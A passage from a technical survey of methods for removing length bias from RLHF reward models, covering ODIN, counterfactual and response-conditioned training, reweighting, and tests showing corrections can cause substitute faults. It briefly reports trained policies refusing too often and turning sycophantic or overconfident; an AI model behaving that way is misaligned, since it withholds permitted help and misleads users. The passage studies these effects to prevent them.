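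This makes the policy result surprising. The starting policy's length-controlled win rate was 17.0%, and counterfactual training more than doubled it. Short responses alone can't explain the gain, because the policy trained with the two-output reward model produced even shorter ones and had a much lower win rate. The counterfactually trained reward model may be more accurate on the policy's own responses than on benchmark responses. The result is weak evidence for the method until someone repeats the experiment with a reward model that scores well above chance.

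Updating only a small set of added weights (LoRA) instead of the whole reward model left accuracy on the Chatbot Arena pairs at 24.8%.

### Keeping length instructions working

A reward model that ignores length can't tell whether a response obeys a request for "80 words or less". *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tries to remove length bias while keeping the model's ability to check such limits.

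They first showed how little some reward models use the prompt. They trained six reward models on OpenAssistant, a set of conversations written and ranked by people, then replaced every test prompt with the words "empty prompt". Accuracy hardly changed. For the model built from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it went from 57.9% to 58.2%, and 89% of the model's preferences stayed the same. This test takes little compute, and any developer can run it on an existing reward model. Although the six models' scores rose strongly with response length, the models did no better than chance at choosing which of two responses obeyed a stated length limit.

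Adding length limits to the prompts of ordinary preference pairs taught the reward models to follow the limits, but made them worse at judging quality. Cai and colleagues therefore keep the response fixed and change the prompt:

loss = −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x₁,y_w)) − λ·log σ(r(x₂,y_l) − r(x,y_l)).

Here x₁ is the original prompt x plus a length limit that the preferred response y_w breaks, so y_w should score lower under x₁ than under x. For example, a 120-word answer should lose points when the prompt asks for at most 80 words. The prompt x₂ adds a limit that the rejected response y_l meets, so y_l should score higher under x₂ than under x. The same response appears on both sides of each comparison, so the reward model can't lower this loss by favouring long responses in general. The constant λ balances the two terms, and training also uses the original pairs.

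These comparisons are between different prompts, so they also constrain the offsets b(x), which ordinary preference data leave free. If the data contained only the comparisons with x₁, the reward model could lower its loss simply by giving every prompt with a length limit a lower offset. This happened in an ablation, where scores fell when the prompt had a limit, even if the response met it. When either kind of comparison was missing, accuracy on length instructions was between 33% and 46%.

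To test quality more fairly, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each test pair twice, once with the preferred response longer and once with it shorter, so a rule that only counts words would score 50%. Average accuracy across the six reward models rose from 58.0% with standard training to 71.3% with the new method. When the researchers rewrote single responses at three lengths, the new reward models' scores also varied less than those of the standard models. As in any rewriting test, some content may have changed along with the length.

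Cai and colleagues then used PPO to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with reward models of two sizes, and tested the resulting policies on AlpacaEval. With the retrained 7-billion-parameter reward model, the average response length was 277, compared with 597 with the standard one, and the win rate against the starting policy was 49.3% instead of 40.3%. A win rate below 50% isn't clear evidence that PPO improved the policy at all, although ties may have lowered it. The retrained reward model was much less harmful than the standard one, but this is a weaker result than the accuracy figures suggest.

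### Reweighting the existing pairs

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) weights each training pair in the loss based on an estimate of how that pair affects the reward model's performance on a benchmark. The prompts and responses stay the same.

The method starts with a reward model trained in the usual way. It samples many slightly altered versions of the network that still fit the training data well. Suppose that the versions with a lower loss on one training pair also tend to have a lower loss on RM-Bench's hard split, where the correct response is the plainer one. Giving that pair more weight should then reduce the loss on the hard split. The *susceptibility* measures this relation:

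susceptibility = −Cov(loss on the split, loss on the pair − average training loss).

A negative value means that giving the pair more weight should lower the split's loss. Wang and colleagues choose a target change in loss for each split and solve for the smallest set of weight changes that should produce these targets. They multiply the weight changes by a strength α and train a new reward model on the reweighted data. If a pair's weight becomes negative, they swap its preferred and rejected responses.

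Their main target was (2, −1, −2) for the easy, normal and hard splits. It deliberately raised the loss on the easy split, where the correct response is the more elaborate one. A finer target set separate changes for chat, code, mathematics, harmful requests and harmless requests that look risky. They tested both targets on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 reward model, using 74,508 pairs from Skywork's preference data. The accuracies are averages over five seeds.

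| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 77.4% |
| Reweighted, main target | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 76.0% |
| Reweighted, finer target | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% | 73.1% |

Retraining with the main target raised accuracy on the hard split by about 14 points and lowered it on the easy split by about the same amount, so the reward model was no more accurate overall. On chat prompts, the two splits started 61 points apart and ended almost equal, at 65.5% and 65.9%. The results on code barely changed.

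The average also hid a serious side effect of reweighting, which cut accuracy on the easy split of harmless requests that look risky from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues traced much of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which a short refusal was rejected in favour of an answer at least twice as long. Reweighting had cut the average weight of these pairs to 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset, so the new reward model learned less about when a refusal is unhelpful. Setting those weights back to 1 reduced the drop from 44 points to 13 and kept the gain on the hard split. Developers who use any length correction should therefore check how it affects refusals, which are often the shortest responses in the data.

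The weights do more than penalise length, since their correlation with the difference in word count was only −0.23. Reweighting based on length alone overcorrected, leaving accuracy higher on the hard split than on the easy one. It also lowered the RewardBench 2 score much more than these weights did.

Computing the susceptibilities took about 2,000 GPU-hours on B200 chips, but other models can reuse the weights. The weights raised hard-split accuracy by 16.0 points on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and 13.6 on a 27-billion-parameter one, but only 2.8 on Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers used RM-Bench as both the target and the main test, and consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings, so neither benchmark is independent. The results also cover only reward models, not policies trained on them.

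### A second model that absorbs the bias

Another approach is to have a separate part of the reward model learn the length bias, then discard that part. *Loose lips sink ships* does this with a *product of experts*. During training, a main reward model with 7 billion parameters and a small "bias-only" model with 560 million jointly predict each preference. The small model has a higher learning rate and receives text blurred by random noise. This setup is meant to make it quickly learn crude cues such as length, so that the main model gains less from learning them. Reinforcement learning then uses only the main model's scores.

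On Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, the pooled Pearson correlation with length fell modestly, from 0.39 to 0.30 for a reward model based on BLOOMZ and from 0.28 to 0.22 for one based on LLaMA. Accuracy with BLOOMZ rose from 66.9% to at most 67.5%.

The bias-only model was about 66.7% accurate. Always choosing the longer response would be right only about 58% of the time on this kind of data, so the bias-only model must have learned more than length. Discarding it may also discard some information about quality.

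The policy results were better. With an Alpaca-based policy, the average response length rose from 513 to 586, compared with 689 under standard PPO. Human judges preferred the new policy to standard PPO 57.5% of the time, counting each tie as half a win. The comparison didn't match the responses for length.

### ODIN's two outputs

*ODIN* puts both parts in a single network. A reward model normally multiplies its hidden state h by one set of weights to get a score. *ODIN* uses two sets, W_Q for quality and W_L for length, which give two outputs, or heads:

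r_Q = W_Q·h and r_L = W_L·h.

Training combines three losses. The *ranking loss* is the usual Bradley-Terry loss applied to the sum of the heads:

−log σ([r_Q(x,y_w) + r_L(x,y_w)] − [r_Q(x,y_l) + r_L(x,y_l)]).

Suppose people preferred the longer of two responses. If the quality head scores it 0.5 points higher and the length head scores it 1 point higher, the total gap is 1.5 and the loss is 0.20. Without the length head, the quality head alone would need a gap of 1.5 to reach the same loss.

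The ranking loss alone doesn't determine which head learns what. The *correlation loss* assigns the roles:

|corr(r_Q, length)| − corr(r_L, length).

The loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality head's output is uncorrelated with length and the length head's output has a perfect positive correlation with length. The training code computes the correlations over each batch, separately for preferred and rejected responses.

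The *orthogonality loss*, |W_Q·W_L|, pushes the two heads to use different directions in the hidden state. Setting W_Q to zero would minimise it trivially, so *ODIN* normalises both sets of weights. Orthogonal weights can still produce correlated outputs, because the hidden state's components can be correlated, so the correlation loss is still necessary.

The total loss adds the three with equal weight. Before reinforcement learning, the developer discards the length head and uses r_Q as the score.

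The original experiments trained Vicuna-7B on 22,065 OpenAssistant pairs. Kendall's rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. This seems an excellent trade-off, since the longer response was preferred in 66% of the test pairs.

Splitting the pairs by length gives a less favourable picture.

| Reward model | Accuracy, longer response preferred | Accuracy, shorter response preferred |
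|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| *ODIN* without the orthogonality loss | 83.3% | 44.8% |
| *ODIN* | 82.4% | 45.4% |

These figures imply that the quality head chose the longer response in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% for the standard reward model and 66% for people. The quality head can still prefer longer responses when the correlation between its scores and length is near zero, because that correlation pools different prompts. In the earlier example, longer responses score higher within both prompt A and prompt B. Adding 3.25 points to every score on prompt B makes the pooled correlation exactly zero but doesn't change the preference for length on either prompt.

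The ranking loss doesn't change when all the scores on a prompt shift by the same amount. A reward model can therefore reduce the correlation loss by adjusting its per-prompt offsets b(x), without losing ranking accuracy. Subtracting each prompt's average score and length before computing the correlation would prevent this, provided that the data include enough responses per prompt.

*ODIN* still improved the policies. In the sweeps described earlier, GPT-4 compared the policies' responses to 300 prompts with the starting policy's, which averaged 220 tokens. The policies trained on the quality head had the best win scores at every length from 210 tokens upwards. Scores on four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning stayed level or rose slightly.

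### Why later tests of ODIN disagree

Three later groups built their own versions of *ODIN*, with mixed results. The table sets them beside the original accuracy figures.

| Reward model | Measure | Standard | Two outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, OpenAssistant (original) | Accuracy on ordinary pairs | 70.1% | 69.2% |
| Vicuna-7B, WebGPT | Accuracy on ordinary pairs | 62.2% | 57.9% |
| Six Qwen and Llama models, OpenAssistant | Average accuracy on length-balanced pairs | 58.0% | 61.6% |
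| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, OpenAssistant | Policy's wins against the starting policy | 38.3% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, OpenAssistant | Policy's wins against the starting policy | 40.3% | 45.0% |
| OpenLLaMA-3B | Policy's length-controlled win rate | 19.0% | 12.2% |

The choice of test pairs explains much of the disagreement about accuracy. Bu and colleagues tested on ordinary WebGPT pairs, where relying less on length lowers accuracy because people more often chose the longer response. Cai and colleagues tested on rewritten pairs where length gives no advantage, and *ODIN*'s design improved accuracy for five of the six reward models. Accuracy fell by 3 points for the sixth, the base version of Qwen2-1.5B.

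The original study compared the best of many runs at matched response lengths and found that *ODIN* had an advantage at lengths near or above the starting policy's. Kim and colleagues instead compared policies at whatever length they reached. Their *ODIN* policy wrote responses half as long as the starting policy's, well below the range where the original study found a benefit. It also did worse than the starting policy, which suggests that training went too far towards brevity. A sweep over the KL coefficient or training duration might have found a better policy.

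Their reward models' near-chance accuracy also limits the comparison. If the quality head has learned little about quality, removing the length signal leaves the policy with little to learn from. Cai and colleagues' reward models had more useful signal. Policies trained on them won more often than policies trained on standard reward models, with responses little more than half as long.

*ODIN* therefore helps in some settings, but a developer can't assume it will help on a new dataset. The most informative test would be to train several policies with each reward model and compare those whose responses are similar in length, as the original study did.

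### Penalties that catch curved relations

*ODIN*'s correlation loss measures only linear relations between score and length. In the earlier example where scores peak at 300 tokens, the correlation is zero, so the loss would change nothing. Three newer methods use more general measures.

Li and colleagues penalise *mutual information*, which is zero only when two quantities are completely independent. Their objective, in a method called DIR, is

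maximise I(predicted preference; prompt and responses) − λ·I(predicted preference; b),

where I is mutual information and b is a biased attribute of the pair, such as which response is longer. Minimising the usual ranking loss takes care of the first term. The second is hard to compute, so DIR trains a small helper network to predict b from the reward model's hidden states. The penalty on each pair is

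log q(b | H) − average over the batch of log q(b′ | H),

where H holds the hidden states of both responses, q is the helper's predicted probability and b′ runs through the attributes of all pairs in the batch. Suppose that the first response is longer in half of the pairs. If the helper correctly gives a 90% probability that it is longer in this pair, the penalty is 1.10. If the hidden states reveal nothing and the helper says 50%, the penalty is 0. Training alternates between improving the helper and changing the reward model so that the helper fails. (The paper's formula gives the penalty the opposite sign, but the text makes the intention clear.)

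Because b compares two responses to the same prompt, the reward model can't avoid the penalty by shifting a prompt's offset, as it can with *ODIN*'s. But the penalty applies to the hidden states and not only the score, which is stricter than removing the bias requires. A reward model needs to represent length to judge whether a response obeys a word limit, so DIR could weaken this ability, which Cai and colleagues try to preserve.

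Li and colleagues report that DIR outperformed earlier debiasing methods and improved RLHF results on several benchmarks. But the best debiased reward model kept most of the standard model's pooled length correlation on RM-Bench.

The *causal reward model* (CRM), proposed in January 2025, requires the reward model's outputs to have the same distribution whatever the value of a spurious feature. For length, short and long responses should have similar output distributions. The penalty is the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the averages of many functions of the outputs between groups, so it can detect differences in spread and shape as well as in the mean. Li and colleagues object that such a constraint can force the scores of different groups together even when the groups differ in quality.

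An independent test of CRM covers biases other than length. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) trained small reward models on data in which the phrase "Yes, you are right" usually accompanied correct answers, then weakened that link in the test data. CRM's worst accuracy across the tests was 54%, compared with 47% for a standard reward model. In a similar test with product reviews, CRM's worst accuracy was 34% and the standard model's was 31%, both below chance.

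Ng and colleagues' own method did better, at 63% and 60%. It encodes each text as two sets of hidden variables, keeps one set independent of the spurious feature, and trains the reward model on that set alone. All the reward models in these tests were small networks on top of BERT, an older language model, so CRM might do better in a full-sized reward model.

*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* learns the shape of the length effect. The method first trains a standard reward model, then fits a small network to the relation between that model's scores and length, and uses the fitted curve to correct the reward model during further training. The paper reports more even scores across lengths, higher length-controlled win rates and less verbose policies. The approach resembles the LOWESS correction and has the same main difficulty, but it builds the adjustment into the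 reward model.

### What each method needs and risks

| Method | What it needs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Length balancing | Enough pairs to discard some | Large loss of accuracy if the reward model had learned little except length |
| Random pairing | Only the existing data | Policies may still grow longer |
| Counterfactual pairs | A language model to write and check many rewrites | Wrong labels when a rewrite loses content |
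| Response-conditioned training | Added length limits and about twice as many pairs | New prompt offsets if the two kinds of comparison are unbalanced |
| Susceptibility reweighting | A benchmark that exposes the bias, heavy computation and a second training run | Overfitting to the benchmark, and side effects on short responses such as refusals |
| Product of experts | A second, smaller model during training | The discarded model may take knowledge of quality with it |
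| *ODIN* | A second output and two extra losses | Zero pooled correlation can hide a preference for length within prompts |
| Information-theoretic penalty | A label for the bias and a helper network | The reward model may lose information needed for length instructions |
| Causal regulariser | Groups defined by the biased feature, with enough responses in each | Real quality differences between the groups disappear |
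| Fitted length curve | A standard reward model and a further round of training | The curve includes the real value of longer answers |

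## Testing a correction on the responses that training produces

A correction can remove the length bias measured on an audit set and still make the trained policy worse. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no statistic computed on a fixed audit set can always rule this out. They also trained policies with a length penalty, which shortened responses as intended but lowered accuracy on factual questions. They use the term *reward bias substitution* for this kind of failure, in which the correction targets one misleading feature but another changes instead, and quality does not improve.

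### Why a correction passes its own audit

An obvious check on a length correction is whether the corrected scores still correlate with length. On the data used for fitting, a straight-line correction always passes this check. The fitted slope is Cov(score, length) / Var(length), so

Cov(score − slope × length, length) = Cov(score, length) − slope × Var(length) = 0.

The result is zero whether the slope came from a bias or from a real advantage of longer answers.

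Training can move the policy towards responses that the audit set hardly contains. Suppose the starting policy nearly always writes 100 to 300 tokens, and the score rises by 0.002 points per token in that range but by 0.01 per token above it. The fitted slope is about 0.002. After that slope is subtracted, a 500-token response still gains 1.6 points over a 300-token one, so the bias returns if the policy starts writing responses longer than 300 tokens.

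Length also varies together with other features. If a correction subtracts w points per token and β is large, the policy's average for any other feature changes by about

−w × Cov(length, feature) / β,

where the covariance is over the starting policy's responses to the same prompt. Hedged answers ("I'm not certain, but...") tend to be longer, which makes the covariance between length and confidence negative. The correction would then make the policy more confident, even though nobody changed how the reward model scores confidence. If longer answers also tend to be more accurate, the same correction lowers accuracy.

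### Success, substitution and overcorrection

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing a policy trained on the corrected scores with one trained on the original scores. They call a feature *spurious* if it carries no information about quality once the prompt and the other features are known.

| True quality | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changes |
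|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful correction | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Overcorrection can happen because the correction is too strong or because the feature it removes was useful. A developer can tell these apart by applying part of the correction, such as a quarter, half or three quarters. If one of these versions produces better responses than no correction, the full version was too strong. If none does, the feature probably carried information about quality.

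### What the theorems prove

The impossibility theorem applies to every statistic that depends only on the audit set, including ranking accuracy, correlation with length and agreement with human ratings. It holds even if the developer knows the true quality of every response in the audit set. For any β, there are four starting policies for which all these statistics are identical but the same correction has four different outcomes.

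The proof uses one prompt and three features, which can be thought of as length, confidence and accuracy, each measured in standard deviations. The score is the sum of all three, while true quality is accuracy alone. The features are uncorrelated in the audit set, and the correction removes length from the score completely. The features are normally distributed under every starting policy, but the correlations between them differ from policy to policy. The results below use β = 1.

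| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful correction |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Confidence falls in the second and third rows, although the word "substitution" suggests a rise. The definition includes any increase or decrease in another spurious feature. Reversing the sign of the correlation between length and confidence would make confidence rise, and the proof would still hold.

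The theorem shows that audit statistics can't guarantee a good outcome, but they may still be informative. According to Lamparth and colleagues' summary, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2025) trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise, then optimised policies against them. The Spearman correlation between benchmark accuracy and policy results was 0.75 under best-of-N and 0.61 under PPO.

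The proof also depends on the audit set being different from the starting policy's own responses. If the responses come from the starting policy and have quality ratings, a developer can estimate the outcome of training by weighting each response in proportion to exp(score/β), as the closed-form optimum does. But the estimate becomes unreliable when training favours responses that the starting policy rarely writes. At a β as small as 0.05, nearly all the weight falls on the highest-scoring response to each prompt, and the estimate is close to best-of-N.

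The second theorem is that the developer can identify the outcome from the true quality and the average of every spurious feature under both trained policies. This follows almost directly, since those quantities define the outcomes. The theorem assumes a complete list of spurious features and an accurate measure of quality. In practice, a developer can show only that the features on a chosen list did not change.

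Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases and found that none had enough evidence to show a successful correction by this standard. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the evidence came from the new best-of-N tests described below. Twelve reported better policies but did not measure enough other features, and the remaining thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on policy quality. The standard is strict, and a missing measurement does not show that a correction failed.

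### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

The main experiment used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts, with

reward = score − λ × tokens / 100.

The scores came from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, listed earlier as Skywork-Llama-8B. Lamparth and colleagues trained four seeds at each λ value of 0, 4 and 8, for twelve runs of 600 steps. They used four responses per prompt and a KL coefficient of 0.02.

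They then tested the policies on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with short answers, and asked each policy for the probability that its answer was correct. They also used 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers many academic subjects. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means confidence is uninformative. The table shows 95% intervals in brackets.

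| Measure | Starting policy | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 (0.53–0.58) | 0.52 (0.47–0.57) | 0.41 (0.29–0.52) |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 (0.78–0.82) | 0.82 (0.80–0.83) | 0.84 (0.82–0.85) |
| AUROC of confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 (0.71–0.74) | 0.71 (0.67–0.74) | 0.65 (0.62–0.69) |
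| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 (0.59–0.62) | 0.61 (0.59–0.63) | 0.62 (0.60–0.63) |

With λ at 8, the policy answered far fewer TriviaQA questions correctly while becoming slightly more confident. Training without the penalty caused neither change, so the penalty must have caused both. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have missed these changes and concluded that the penalty worked.

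Overconfidence, the gap between average confidence and accuracy, grew from 0.24 to 0.43, mostly because accuracy fell by 0.15. Average confidence rose by only 0.04.

The stronger penalty was also probably excessive. This reward model had a within-prompt length correlation of only 0.134 on AlpacaEval prompts, though this was measured with a smaller policy. Training without a penalty lengthened responses by just 12 tokens, though a 256-token cap limited any growth. With λ at 4, the average length was already slightly below the starting policy's, and the drop in accuracy was not statistically clear. The experiment therefore shows that a strong penalty can do harm when the reward model has little length bias, but not that a well-fitted correction would do the same harm.

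Lamparth and colleagues classify the result as harmful substitution because stated confidence changed. They attribute the change to the penalty discouraging hedging, which the reward model already scores lower. Fein and colleagues found evidence of this bias in all five of their reward models, including this one. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is..." to correct answers lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%.

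The explanation is plausible but untested. It would gain support if the reward model's scores rose with stated confidence among the trained policy's responses to the same prompt, after adjusting for length. The penalty might instead have reduced accuracy directly, with the small rise in confidence as a side effect. The researchers also did not check whether the penalised policies declined to answer more often, which would also lower accuracy, though they consider this unlikely.

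Correlations between features of responses don't reliably predict how penalising one feature will change another. Lamparth and colleagues also analysed 14,375 responses to people who had described a personal conflict and whom Reddit users judged to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were 124.5 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the prompt, which suggests that a length penalty might make a policy more sycophantic. In the GRPO runs, however, the share of correct answers that the policy abandoned when a user questioned them was 0.58 without a penalty, 0.65 with λ at 4 and 0.60 with λ at 8, with no clear trend. The results may differ because the two measures capture different kinds of sycophancy.

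The side effect may also differ between set-ups. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025), again as Lamparth and colleagues summarise it, tested a length penalty under PPO with three other language models. Quality still declined late in training, and the remaining fault was that the models refused too often. That finding came from reading examples, with no measured comparison against policies trained without the penalty.

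The GRPO results cover one policy model, one reward model and one set of training prompts. They also varied considerably across the four seeds, with an interval for accuracy of 0.29 to 0.52 when λ was 8.

### Best-of-N tests of two corrections

Lamparth and colleagues also tested two published corrections, LOWESS calibration and the linear probe, without training a policy. They used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to generate 64 responses to each prompt. They fitted each correction on some of the prompts and used the corrected scores to choose the best response to each of 512 new AlpacaEval prompts and 807 new GSM8K problems.

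On AlpacaEval, LOWESS nearly eliminated the pooled correlation between reward and length, but not the correlations within prompts, which the table gives for each reward model. The length-controlled win rates below compare responses chosen after correction with those chosen by the uncorrected reward model, so 50% means no difference.

| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation, original | With LOWESS | With probe | Win rate, LOWESS | Win rate, probe |
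|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

After LOWESS, all four stronger reward models had negative within-prompt correlations, three of them further from zero than before. On GSM8K, the correlations for the same four models rose to between 0.074 and 0.146. The pooled fit is again the likely cause. If harder mathematics problems have longer answers and lower scores, the pooled trend slopes downwards, and subtracting it gives long answers a bonus on every problem.

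LOWESS significantly lowered the win rate for two reward models and raised it for two, but no change was larger than 1.8 points. It also reduced AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 71.5% to 67.9%. The other four changed by 0.6 points or less.

The probe did better, moving every length correlation on AlpacaEval towards zero and improving the win rate for four of the five reward models. On GSM8K, it raised DeBERTa's accuracy from 32.8% to 36.4% and changed the others by at most 0.2 points. But the win rate for AllenAI-Llama-8B fell to 46.2%, the worst in the table, even though its length correlation ended near zero. This reward model had little length bias to begin with, so the probe may have removed something useful. The comparison is also not independent, because three of the probe's developers worked on this study.

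These tests are weaker evidence for the impossibility theorem than they may appear. Best-of-N chooses among the starting policy's responses, so a developer could have found the problem with LOWESS by computing the within-prompt correlation on a suitable audit set. The results for AllenAI-Llama-8B are better support for the theorem's practical conclusion, because quality fell even though the within-prompt correlation was near zero.

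### Judging quality when lengths differ

AI judges often prefer longer responses, which makes it hard to tell whether a correction improved quality. The length-controlled win rate is a statistical adjustment for this problem. Dubois, Liang and Hashimoto introduced it in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024). They fit a logistic regression to a judge's choices between a model's responses and those of a fixed baseline:

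log-odds of winning = model effect + φ × tanh(d/s) + prompt effect.

Here d is the difference in length between the two responses, s is the standard deviation of these differences, and φ measures how much length affects the judge. The tanh function levels off, so a very large difference has little more effect than a large one. The prompt effect accounts for prompts that suit one model better than the other. Setting the length term to zero and averaging the predicted probabilities over prompts gives the length-controlled win rate.

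For example, suppose the model effect is 0.4, φ is 0.8, the prompt effect is zero and the model's responses are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is then 0.61, so the predicted win rate is 73%. Without the length term, it is 60%.

The adjustment treats a longer response the same way whether the judge chose it for its length or for its useful detail, so it may remove deserved credit. It also relies on extrapolation if nearly all of a policy's responses are much longer than the baseline's.

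The length-controlled win rate can still vary with length. Lamparth and colleagues cite a test from *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2025), in which changing only the requested length moved one model's length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29%. Differences of one or two points, like many of those in the best-of-N tests, are therefore hard to interpret when the policies' responses differ in length.

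*ODIN* avoids the regression by comparing policies that write responses of similar length. For each correction, it trains many policies with different settings, plots each policy's quality against its average response length, and draws a curve through the best result at each length. A correction is better if its curve is higher over the range of lengths the developer would accept. This also prevents a correction from looking good just because its policy happened to produce responses of a favourable length.

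The measure of quality in *ODIN* is

win score = 50 + 100 × (wins − losses) / number of prompts.

A policy with 150 wins, 90 losses and 60 ties against the starting policy scores 70. GPT-4 judged every pair twice, with the responses in reverse order the second time, to reduce the effect of its bias towards one position. The plots include up to three checkpoints from each run: the one at step 500, the final one, and the one with the highest reward on held-out prompts.

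Comparing methods by their best checkpoint at each length favours the method with more checkpoints. With 300 prompts, a win score near 50 has a standard error of about 5 points. If ten equally good checkpoints had independent errors, the highest-scoring one would appear about 8 points better than it was. A fair comparison therefore uses the same number of runs for each method, then scores the chosen checkpoints again on new prompts.

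### Cheap trials before a full run

Best-of-N is the test that takes the least compute to show how a correction affects the responses that a policy would favour. The AlpacaEval test above needed about 33,000 responses, and a developer can reuse them for every correction being compared. The developer picks the highest-scoring response to each prompt with and without the correction, then compares the two sets for quality, length and other features.

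Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so it can't reveal whether a correction changes their scale and thereby the effective β. It also can choose only from responses that the starting policy wrote. For N = 64, the KL divergence from the starting policy is at most ln 64 − 63/64, or about 3.2, and a long training run can exceed that.

A short reinforcement learning run covers both gaps, although it may end before later faults appear. Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness, and testing two starting policies from different model families. Refusals are also worth measuring, since they got worse under susceptibility reweighting. The judge of quality should not share the reward model's training data or grading criteria, or it may have the same faults.

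### A checklist from raw scores to a trial run

The right-hand column separates steps that researchers have tested by training policies from those that rest on weaker evidence.

| Step | Experimental support |
|---|---|
| 1. Sample at least eight responses to each of a few hundred training prompts from the starting policy. Score them with the training code, read the extremes, and test truncated and empty responses. | Tests of scores only. Removing the end marker, for example, made most of the affected reward models much worse at detecting mismatched responses. |
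| 2. Measure the within-prompt variance, and look for another reward model if it is very low. | Training runs show that very low variance slows learning. They don't support choosing between moderate values. |
| 3. Divide the scores by their within-prompt standard deviation, or retune β. | Mathematics only. |
| 4. With GRPO and a learned reward model, try leaving out the division by each group's standard deviation. | Most training comparisons favour this, but one with several rewards found serious harm. |
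| 5. Measure length dependence within prompts, and compare it with human ratings of the same responses. | Best-of-N tests show that pooled correlations can mislead. The comparison with human ratings rests on argument. |
| 6. Replace any division by response length in the loss with a constant. | Training runs on mathematics problems, with mixed evidence on the size of the effect. |
| 7. If the reward model still overrates length, fit a correction within prompts on half of the audit set and check it on the other half. | Mathematics for a straight line. The tests of LOWESS used pooled scores. |
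| 8. Restore the within-prompt standard deviation of the corrected scores. | Mathematics only. |
| 9. Run best-of-N on new prompts with and without the correction. Compare quality, length, confidence, sycophancy and refusals. | Best-of-N tests exposed losses from two published corrections. How well such tests predict the results of training is less certain. |
| 10. Run short training trials with none, half and all of the correction, using several seeds. | One GRPO experiment found harm that length and MMLU scores missed. Theory supports adding a second starting policy. |
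| 11. Plot quality against length for every checkpoint, and compare the corrections at similar lengths. | *ODIN* used this method with PPO and ReMax, and human raters agreed with its ranking at three lengths. |
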